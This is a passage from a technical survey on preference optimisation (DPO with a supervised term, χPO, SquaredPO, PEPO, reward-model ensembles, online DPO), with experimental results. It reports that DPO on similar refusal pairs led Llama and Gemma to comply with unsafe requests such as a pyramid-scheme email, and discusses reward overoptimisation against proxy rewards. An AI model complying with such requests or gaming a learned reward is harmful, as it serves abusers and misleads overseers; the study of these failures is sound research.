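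On a benchmark such as GSM8K, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the variation between seeds. Ignoring the noise from a limited set of questions, detecting a 3-point gain takes about ten runs per method if the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 points, and three if it is 0.6.

To support the conclusion that the methods are equally good, a developer needs more than a non-significant result. They can decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, as Yuan did with a limit of 5 points, and then check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. With a limit of 3 points, this takes roughly as much data as detecting a 3-point gain.

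## Failures that remain with the supervised term in place

Training with the SFT term can produce a worse model even when every training curve looks normal. The term directly raises the probability of only the responses it trains on, and the model learns their faults too. It protects other behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or answering in a fixed format, only indirectly, through shared parameters.

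### Refusals that turn into compliance

An alarming case of likelihood displacement came from an attempt by Razin and colleagues to make two 2024 chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most such requests. The researchers ran DPO on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one.

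On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so the drops don't reflect a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

The problem came from the preference pairs, because for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and both of Llama's responses declined and offered other help, in slightly different words. After DPO, Llama wrote the email. A pair like this contains no information about whether to refuse, and its two responses are so similar that DPO made both less probable. Complying became more probable instead, as "Yes" did when the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never".

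Razin and colleagues tried three remedies: adding an SFT term, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses (by length-normalised CHES score), and replacing the pairs with human-labelled ones that each contained one refusal and one non-refusal.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −48.1 | −59.2 | Fell sharply |
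| DPO with SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | Did not drop |
| DPO on the least similar 5% of pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | Did not drop |

Filtering probably did better because it removes the harmful training signal, whereas the SFT term only counteracts it. Even with the term, training on a pair of refusals still lowers the probability of the rejected one. When neither response is a refusal, the term itself does harm, because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which answers an unsafe request.

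The comparison was fair to the SFT term, since Razin and colleagues tried three weights for it and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. A more serious doubt is that some of the benefit may come from training less. Keeping 5% of the data leaves only about 18 pairs, so at their batch size of 32 one pass is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and keeping more made refusal rates drop again.

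The chosen log-probability was again a poor indicator of quality. Adding the SFT term raised it and filtering lowered it, yet filtering produced more refusals.

In a new run, the symptom is that the refusal rate falls, or fails to rise, while the loss improves. One way to check for this is to sample every checkpoint on held-out unsafe prompts and have a judge label the responses. The check should also include some harmless prompts, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

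Changing the data should come before raising the SFT weight. A developer who has labelled responses as refusals or non-refusals can drop every pair whose responses are the same type. Razin and colleagues didn't test this simpler rule, but same-type pairs tended to have the highest similarity scores in their data, and training on either kind of same-type pair alone lowered the refusal rate. On ordinary chat data, where displacement is often benign, discarding 85–95% of the pairs would be wasteful.

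### Abilities that the preference pairs don't exercise

A model can also lose a skill unrelated to the preferences. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with the combined loss, using eight random seeds, and tested it on three tasks about company filings, each with 160 questions. The extraction task was to pull a company's ticker symbol, a section and a date out of a passage, the JSON task was to write a call to a software tool, and the routing task was to answer with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

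| Task | Preference pairs for this task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | None | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| JSON tool calls | 200 of 647 | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.6 to −2.5 |
| Routing | None | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.7 to −24.7 |

Routing got worse on every seed, ending between 48.8% and 76.9%. Its lack of preference data can't be the whole explanation, because extraction had none either and held up. Yuan suspects a clash of formats. The other 447 pairs favour analyses of about 200 words, whereas routing calls for a bare label. But extraction also had an advantage, because at least half of its questions shared a company and a section with the preference data. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

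The SFT term kept the chosen responses at almost exactly their starting probability, as intended. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses, whose average probability per token fell by a factor of more than a million. The combined loss does nothing to prevent this drop.

The experiment can't show that this suppression destroyed the routing skill, because the DPO push on the rejected responses, the DPO push on the chosen ones and the SFT push all changed the same weights, and Yuan had no run without the SFT term. The SFT term may itself have caused the damage, since about 70% of its targets were long analyses, and at the start it pushed on them twice as hard as DPO did. However, most of the invalid routing answers were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, rather than prose. This suggests interference from financial vocabulary more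 than a tendency towards long answers.

The failure also changed character during training:

| Point in training | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 of 180 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Margin of about 3 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| End | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The late recovery came entirely from better formatting, while the choice of label kept getting worse. Routing had already dropped 8.6 points by step 20. The lack of learning-rate warm-up may have caused some of that early drop.

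*GAW-PO* (2026) may explain the smaller loss on tool calls. Its hypothesis is that DPO damages useful behaviour by penalising the correct parts of rejected responses. In its experiments, plain DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked at a β of about 0.02 and fell sharply at lower values, which let the policy move further from the reference. In Yuan's tool-calling pairs, the rejected response had the same arguments as the chosen one but the wrong tool name, so DPO was penalising correct arguments. Of the 45 tool calls that the model newly got wrong across the eight seeds, 35 had the right tool and the wrong ticker symbol. This fits the hypothesis, but the chosen responses contained the same arguments, so DPO also acted to raise the probability of those arguments, and neither study tested the connection.

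None of the usual monitors would have caught the routing failure. The margin on held-out pairs was 6.98, close to the 7.12 on training pairs, and the KL divergence on extraction answers was only about 0.08 nats per token.

General benchmarks might also have missed this failure. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks by 2.8 points, while one model trained with DPO and an SFT term gained 3.9 points. So the combined loss does not always reduce general ability. But such benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of given options, so a model can do well on them and still be unable to produce a valid label.

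A better check is to run a small test of each task the model must still perform, in the format the real application uses. Testing should start within the first few per cent of training and count invalid outputs separately from wrong ones. With 160 questions, a single run is enough to detect a fall of 9 points but may miss one of 3 or 4.

If a task gets worse, the easiest first change is to add correct examples of it to the SFT data, so that the SFT term covers that task. Yuan didn't try this, and it may not be enough. If it isn't, one run without the SFT term and one without the DPO loss will show which of them causes the decline. The study covers only one small model, an adapter with 0.034% of its parameters, and synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart. Full fine-tuning on human preferences could give different results.

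### Imitating weak or unfamiliar answers

Imitating chosen responses can make the policy worse when some of them merely beat something worse. In the email example, suppose that the polite answer beats the curt one in 70% of the pairs, and the curt answer beats the advice to ignore the professor in the other 30%. The comparisons are consistent, and the best policy always answers politely. But the curt answer makes up 30% of the chosen responses, so the SFT loss alone is lowest when the policy gives the curt answer 30% of the time.

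If β is 1, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and each answer has its own logit, the combined loss has an exact minimum. With an SFT weight of w on the summed log-probability, the policy that minimises it gives the polite answer a probability of

0.7(1 + w) / (0.7 + w)

| SFT weight w | Initial ratio of SFT push to DPO push | Probability of the polite answer |
|---|---|---|
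| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 96% |
| 1 | 200% | 82% |
| 5 | 1,000% | 74% |
| SFT loss only | – | 70% |

As the weight on the supervised loss grows, the quality of the policy's responses falls from that of the best chosen responses to their average. More training won't help, because the loss is lowest at that average.

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, make the related complaint that DPO's own KL constraint is excessively conservative. They trained Llama 2 70B Chat to answer hotel reviews, with managers' real replies as the chosen responses. Some of those replies were poor, and in their view the constraint kept the policy close to them. They would rather keep the policy within the range of responses the data support, without making it match how often each kind occurs. In the email example, the policy could then always be polite.

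Wang and Ge's argument seems to conflict with the evidence that DPO often drifts too far from the reference policy. Both can be true, since the constraint may hold the policy back on familiar responses while having little effect on unfamiliar ones. Wang and Ge did not study an SFT term, but their argument applies to it at least as well, because the term explicitly trains the policy to match the chosen responses.

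Even excellent answers can be poor training targets if the model would never have written them. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *3D-Properties*, using plain DPO on Baichuan2 models and competition mathematics. The chosen answers were either the dataset's solutions or the best of eight answers from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan model. The rejected answers came from that model or from an early Qwen model. GPT-4 marked the results from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

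| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

When Baichuan's wrong answers were the rejected ones, switching the chosen answers to the dataset's correct solutions removed nearly all the gain. This evidence is imperfect because GPT-4 both picked Baichuan's best answers and marked the tests, and because on the larger model the last row did better than the two above it. The Olmo 3 results also show that unfamiliar pairs don't always ruin DPO, even when supervised training on the same chosen responses harms the model.

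One likely reason is that the SFT loss is largest on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In an unfamiliar solution, many of these tokens reflect notation and phrasing, so much of the update trains the model to copy style.

A heavy weight makes all these failures worse, and Cho and colleagues warn that it also increases the risk of overfitting. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best AlpacaEval score at 0.03. The researchers stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss then roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training. That limit is convenient, but the ratio of the two gradients' sizes is a better guide, because equal losses don't imply equal gradients.

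Yan and colleagues reached the same limit by giving rejected responses a smaller β than chosen ones. With β at 0.1 for chosen responses, results on Chinese poems with strict rules for rhyme and line length improved as β for rejected responses was lowered to about 0.08, then got worse below that. They suspect that DPO had begun to behave like supervised fine-tuning and generalised less well. On mathematics, though, a value of 0.01 still beat plain DPO, so the best value depends on the task.

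Imitation can also teach a model to make things up. In one of Wang and Ge's examples, a motel manager replies to a guest's review by explaining that all the cheaper rooms were taken, which the review never mentioned. A model trained to produce that reply from the review alone learns to invent such details. To prevent this, Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract these facts from the replies and added them to the training prompts. They describe the problem in the supervised stage, but an SFT term has the same effect during preference training. If the chosen answer to the student says "I was in hospital last week" and the prompt doesn't, the model learns to make up excuses.

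The typical symptom is that the chosen log-probability rises while judged quality levels off, and fresh samples start to share the length, stock phrases or invented details of the chosen responses. A blind comparison of the policy's samples with both the chosen responses and the reference policy's samples can confirm the diagnosis. If the policy's samples have become more like the chosen responses but are judged worse than the reference policy's, the problem is the chosen responses used as targets. Checking whether each specific fact in a sample appears in the prompt helps identify invented details.

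Changing the targets is the better first step, either by dropping weak chosen responses from the SFT term, replacing them with the model's own best answers, or adding missing facts to the prompts. Lowering the SFT weight also helps, but it reduces the protection against displacement.

### Later training against a learned reward

Developers often follow DPO with online reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious DPO stage makes this second stage less safe.

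They trained Qwen3-14B with plain DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They trained each model further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward, and tracked its real accuracy. They measured damage by scaling the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the amount by which the reward exceeded the accuracy over the run.

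| β in DPO | Damage during online training |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The model with the largest β, the most conservative one, did worst, but the evidence is weak. With one run per setting, the three results would fall in this order one time in six even if β had no effect. The online stage had its own KL penalty, which also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages. For most of the training, the scaled proxy was below the scaled accuracy, which is the reverse of reward hacking. In the run with the smallest β, the gap reached about minus 3 million, and the damage measure counts negative gaps as zero.

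The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β makes the model's output less varied, so that it explores less and finds the reward models' blind spots sooner. Yet the three DPO models had nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during online training. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support.

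The study varied β and never used an SFT term, so it gives no reason to remove one. The general warning is still sensible, because pessimism in the first stage guards against errors in the reward implied by the preference pairs, while the second stage introduces a new reward model with its own errors. An SFT term used only in the DPO loss does not protect against those.

Ordinary overoptimisation can still start after the switch to online training. To test whether the first stage matters, one can start identical online runs from a DPO checkpoint and a combined-loss checkpoint, with the same KL coefficient and at least three seeds each. If both deteriorate, the SFT term is not the cause. Either way, the first remedy is to shorten the online run by returning to the checkpoint where independently measured quality peaked. The next is to fix the reward model, before changing any DPO settings.

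## Choosing between the supervised term and other remedies

Adding an SFT term to DPO takes almost no extra compute, but its benefit depends on the quality of the responses it imitates, and its guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks without further argument. Other remedies penalise drift more heavily, train several models and favour what they agree on, or replace old responses with fresh ones. Some need no more compute than DPO, while others multiply the compute needed for training or for generating every answer.

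### χPO: a heavier penalty on rare responses

Huang and colleagues argue that DPO overoptimises because its KL penalty is too weak. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which measures how much more probable a response has become. The KL divergence is the policy's average of log z, so it grows slowly even when z is huge. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows in proportion to z itself:

χ² divergence = ½ · (average of z over the policy's responses − 1)

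If the preference data come from the reference policy, this average is also the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use. The penalty is therefore large when the data provide little information about the policy's responses.

Their method, χPO, penalises both divergences. The algebra that leads to DPO then gives almost the same loss, with z + log z in place of log z:

χPO loss = −log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] )

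The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The χ² penalty would not work alone, because the optimal policy under it can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then can't be recovered from the policy.

Suppose a response becomes 100 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. In DPO, its implicit reward must exceed that of a response with unchanged probability by β · log 100, or 4.6β. In χPO, the gap must be β(100 + log 100 − 1), or 103.6β. At β = 0.1, these gaps are 0.46 and 10.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first gap corresponds to 61 in 100 labellers preferring the response, a rate that a few noisy labels could produce. The second corresponds to all but about one labeller in 30,000 preferring it.

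The difference is just as large for the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty alone lets a response become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as under the reference policy. χPO's combined penalty limits the factor to 1 + 1/β, or 11. If the advice to ignore the professor has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, and the estimated reward is wrongly 1 for this advice and 0 for everything else, the best policy gives the advice 69% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.09% of the time under the combined penalty.

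χPO also copes with the earlier example of the two gambles, in which the combined loss could put 99.99% of the probability on a worthless gamble. With the same mistaken reward and the same β, χPO gives the safe answer 99.2% and the gamble 0.8%. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO that needs good coverage of only one policy and does not need a convex class.

Their experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, is small. The table shows win rates at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

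| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual settings (first row), the differences between the methods are within the noise. χPO tolerates a small β and long training better, though it also overoptimises by the fourth epoch at β = 0.05. A developer who tunes β and keeps the best checkpoint would gain little from switching to χPO, at least on this task.

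χPO also relies on the reference policy resembling the source of the data. Barla and colleagues built a test with three answers in which the data source gave the best answer 93% of the time, but the reference policy gave it 0.025% of the time and a worse answer 99.95%. χPO chose a worse answer. It treats a low reference probability as a sign of uncertainty, even when the dataset contains plenty of comparisons involving that answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses before χPO should reduce this mismatch.

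### SquaredPO: resisting displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* treats DPO and χPO as members of one family. Each penalises the reference policy's average of a function f(z), and the slope of f replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss. For DPO, f is z log z. If the slope has a limit at zero, this replacement works exactly when that limit is minus infinity, because the best policy then gives every response some probability. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but this is unnecessary.

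The whole family shares a weakness because the loss involves only the responses in the dataset. The paper proves that the loss would be the same if the penalty ignored all other responses. If the penalty does ignore them, and some unseen response has an estimated reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. Here c is the value of z at which f is lowest, which is 0.37 for DPO and 0.57 for χPO.

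SquaredPO, the method that the paper proposes, uses f = ½(log z)². This is lowest at z = 1, so the argument no longer forces the responses in the dataset to lose probability. The loss is

SquaredPO loss = −log σ( β(log z_w)/z_w − β(log z_l)/z_l )

This is DPO with β divided by z for each response. If the chosen response's probability falls to a tenth of its reference value, its effective β becomes ten times as large, so the loss penalises a further fall heavily.

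The three losses allow very different movements in log-probability. The table shows how far one response's log-probability has to move to produce a margin of 5 at β = 0.1 if the other's doesn't change.

| Loss | Rise in the chosen response | Fall in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 nats | 50 nats |
| χPO | 3.9 nats | 49 nats |
| SquaredPO | Cannot produce it | 2.9 nats |

χPO restrains rises but hardly restrains falls. When both responses lose probability, z is close to zero and the χPO loss behaves almost exactly like DPO. SquaredPO does the reverse. A small fall in the rejected response is enough, so the loss soon stops pushing it down. The chosen response can add at most 0.37β to the margin, which it does at 2.7 times its reference probability.

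The main experiment trained adapters for Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts at β = 0.01. GPT-4 compared the adapted model's summaries with the original model's.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. DPO after one epoch had the highest score in the table, though the three methods were almost level at that point, at 29.2% to 29.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Part of SquaredPO's stability may come from changing the model less, since the same β permits far smaller changes under SquaredPO than under DPO. The researchers did not compare it with DPO at a larger β. They also didn't tune SquaredPO, so it may have room to improve.

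The effect on displacement was much clearer. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. Chosen responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO, and the paper proves only that its condition on f is necessary to prevent displacement, not that it is sufficient. The experiments did not include DPO with an SFT term, which addresses the same problem more directly.

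### PEPO: several policies that have to agree

Policies trained on different comparisons should make different mistakes about responses that the data cover poorly. PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains one adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies gives it:

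π_out(y|x) = minimum of π₁(y|x), …, π_L(y|x), divided by the sum of these minima over all responses

The full version first rescales each policy, using the log-ratios of responses outside that policy's part of the data. The simpler form is enough to show the effect on the three-policy email example.

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average | Minimum, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
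| Polite | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 77% |
| Curt | 30% | 10% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| Ignore the professor | 10% | 40% | 5% | 18% | 8% |

Policy 2 overrates the advice to ignore the professor. Averaging the policies leaves this advice at 18%, while the minimum rule cuts it to 8%.

Summing the minima over every possible response is infeasible, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. One policy generates a response, which is accepted with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability the sampling policy gives it. If the response is rejected, the same policy generates another. In the example, this takes about 1.5 attempts on average. Long responses are much harder to sample, because two policies' log-probabilities for the same 300-token answer can easily differ by 5 nats. If the sampling policy gives the higher probability, the chance of acceptance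 is only 0.7%.

The acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and the system often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluating an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore used a faster version for most experiments, which applies the minimum rule to each next token and rescales over the vocabulary. This version took 1.25 hours on the same kind of GPU.

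Even the fast version has to run every policy for every token. Memory is less of a problem, since each adapter adds only about 0.5–1.5% to the size of the model. Training takes about as much total compute as one DPO run, and running it in parallel on four GPUs cut the time per epoch from 3.6 hours to 0.9.

The experiments used UltraFeedback and four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped. PEPO's rose and levelled off when it used enough policies, which was three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more policies to the 7-billion-parameter models lowered the win rate because each policy had less data.

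Barla and colleagues also compare their method directly with both χPO and DPO with an SFT term, which is rare. The table shows win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval, with each method at its best epoch and Llama 3 70B as the judge.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead over the SFT term is too large to be noise from the choice of questions. The gap between χPO and the SFT term is negligible on Llama but about 10 points on Mistral.

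But this is not a good test of the usual combined loss, because the SFT term trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. The SFT term also had a weight of 0.005. At β = 0.1, its initial push on the chosen response would be 10% as strong as DPO's if the code sums log-probabilities, but only 0.03% as strong if it averages them over 300 tokens. All runs used a single seed, and the win rates were not controlled for length.

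It is also unclear how much of PEPO's gain comes from pessimism. A variant for rejection sampling averaged the policies' probabilities and subtracted their standard deviation times a coefficient. The theory requires a coefficient of √(L − 1) for L policies, or about 1.4 for three, but 0.1 worked better. Ordinary averaging may therefore explain much of the improvement.

Unlike the guarantees for χPO and the combined loss, PEPO's doesn't require the developer to know what distribution produced the data. However, it covers only finite sets of prompts and responses, with a separate parameter for each prompt-response pair, and it requires many policies. For one prompt, 20 possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 32 policies, but three worked best in a simulation of that size.

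PEPO doesn't produce a single checkpoint either, so it suits the last stage of training but not an intermediate one. Its policies can also all make the same mistake if the labellers share a bias, such as overrating long answers.

### Pessimism in a separate reward model

Developers who train a separate reward model can use the same idea before optimising the policy. They train several reward models, usually three to ten, and combine their scores for each response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three rules:

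- The mean rule averages the scores.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
- The variance-penalised rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean.

The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, but the study offered little guidance on choosing between them or setting λ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat a response's reward as a distribution p instead of a single number. An adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The adversary's best choice gives an effective reward of

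−β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over p)

The proof uses the same rearrangement as the solution of the RLHF objective. When β is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution is so high that the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the result is the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β), so the KL coefficient gives a default value for λ.

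The approximation fails, for example, when eight reward models score a suspicious response at 2 and two score it at −2. The mean is then 1.2, but the minimum is −2.

| β | Exact effective reward | Variance-penalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

At β = 0.1, a common value, the variance-penalised rule gives a reward far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the rule for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. A simple safeguard is to keep the penalised reward from falling below the lowest model's score, because the exact value can't fall below it.

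The formula λ = 1/(2β) also uses the same β to limit both how far the policy moves and how far the adversary can distort the rewards. Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity and note that they need not be. Their paper contains no experiments, so 1/(2β) is best treated as one value to try in a sweep over λ.

Eisenstein and colleagues reported that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. One explanation is that the rule discards every score except the lowest. They also found that the members can share the same faults, in which case no way of combining their scores helps.

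An ensemble needs several reward models in memory or several passes per response. Putting a Bayesian last layer on one reward model avoids this, because it gives a mean and a variance in a single pass. Miao and colleagues also use a single model, the one with the compressed representation described earlier. They reduce each response's reward by a penalty that grows with the response's distance from the supervised model's responses in that representation. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the representation space, and found that it improved on their reward model alone. Huang and colleagues also give a version of χPO for separate reward models, which subtracts roughly β · z from each response's reward during reinforcement learning.

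### Fresh responses from the current policy

DPO keeps training on the same responses even after the policy no longer generates anything like them. Online training instead samples responses from the current policy, ranks them and trains on the rankings. The rankings can come from people, a program or a reward model trained on the original pairs.

It is surprising that the last option helps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same solutions if training is exact and the reward model can represent exactly the set of rewards that policies encode.

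Yet the two-stage method often performs better in practice. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* carefully compares the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons selected the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

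| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO for two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of gradient steps, online DPO from the SFT model scored about 6 points higher than ordinary DPO at both model sizes. Each figure is an average over three seeds. On the smaller model, online training after DPO also scored 7 points higher than a second epoch of DPO, and it used no new human labels.

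Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples than a complicated one, so the reward model makes better use of the comparisons. Online training then searches only the policies that are optimal for a fairly simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. The researchers tested five other explanations, including better regularisation and more varied training data, and found evidence that none of them accounts for the whole gap.

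Their own explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tried two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- For two-word summaries, online training raised DPO's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- In the other task, the score measured how much of a hidden reference summary the model reproduced in order. Judging this requires knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online training scored 0.352 and DPO 0.354.

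The explanation passed both tests, although two tasks with one small model can't establish it.

They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of up to 25 responses as well as one the same size as the policy. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation, because best-of-25 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 2.3 nats from the reference policy and would not expose errors that appear further from it. A small reward model may be good enough for a short online run and still fail in a long one.

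New labels from people or a program are better protection, because they correct the reward where the policy has drifted. If the policy starts telling students to ignore their professors, labellers will reject that answer, and the next round of training will include the comparison. Huang and colleagues consider this effective but note that collecting the labels is expensive and often impractical. Labelling costs least for problems with checkable answers, and Pang and colleagues combined it with an SFT term over four rounds on such problems.

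The right sign for the SFT term is less clear once new labels are available. Cen and colleagues reverse the sign to encourage exploration, and Huang and colleagues point to another online method that reverses it and has a guarantee that doesn't require a convex class. Pang and colleagues kept the usual sign and still saw large gains. The usual sign makes sense when the chosen answers are known to be correct, but reversing it is worth testing when the aim is to find better kinds of answer.

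### Matching the remedy to the situation

Developers should first check whether the chosen answers are worth imitating, because this takes little effort and can rule the SFT term in or out. After that, the choice depends mainly on the developer's resources. A run may match several rows of the table, and some remedies are easy to combine, such as an SFT term and fresh responses. "Judgement" marks advice that follows from the evidence but has not been tested directly in an experiment.

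| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main extra cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program has verified the chosen answers | DPO with SFT term | Almost none | Experiment, with large gains in mathematics |
| The chosen answers are of doubtful quality | DPO stopped at its best checkpoint, with an SFT term only on answers that pass a quality check | Judging samples and chosen answers | Experiment for early stopping; judgement for the quality check |
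| The pairs come from the reference policy, and only one model is affordable | χPO | Almost none | Theory for the guarantee; experiment for long runs and small β |
| The pairs come from unknown models, and only one model is affordable | SFT on good chosen answers, then DPO with a light SFT term | One supervised stage | Judgement, with small gains from the SFT term in experiments |
| The pairs come from unknown models, and several adapters are affordable | PEPO | Several passes for every token; no single checkpoint | Experiment on four models; theory only for small finite problems |
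| Chosen responses keep losing probability and their replacements are worse | DPO with SFT term, then SquaredPO | Almost none | Experiment for each; judgement for the order |
| Several separate reward models are affordable | Ensemble with a variance penalty | Training and running each model | Experiment for the rule; theory for λ = 1/(2β) |
| No new labels are available, but judging is easier than writing | Online DPO with a reward model trained on the existing pairs | Generating and scoring responses | Experiment on models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters |
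| New labels are available | Sampling from the current policy, relabelling and retraining | Labelling in every round | Experiment where a program checks answers; theory and judgement elsewhere |
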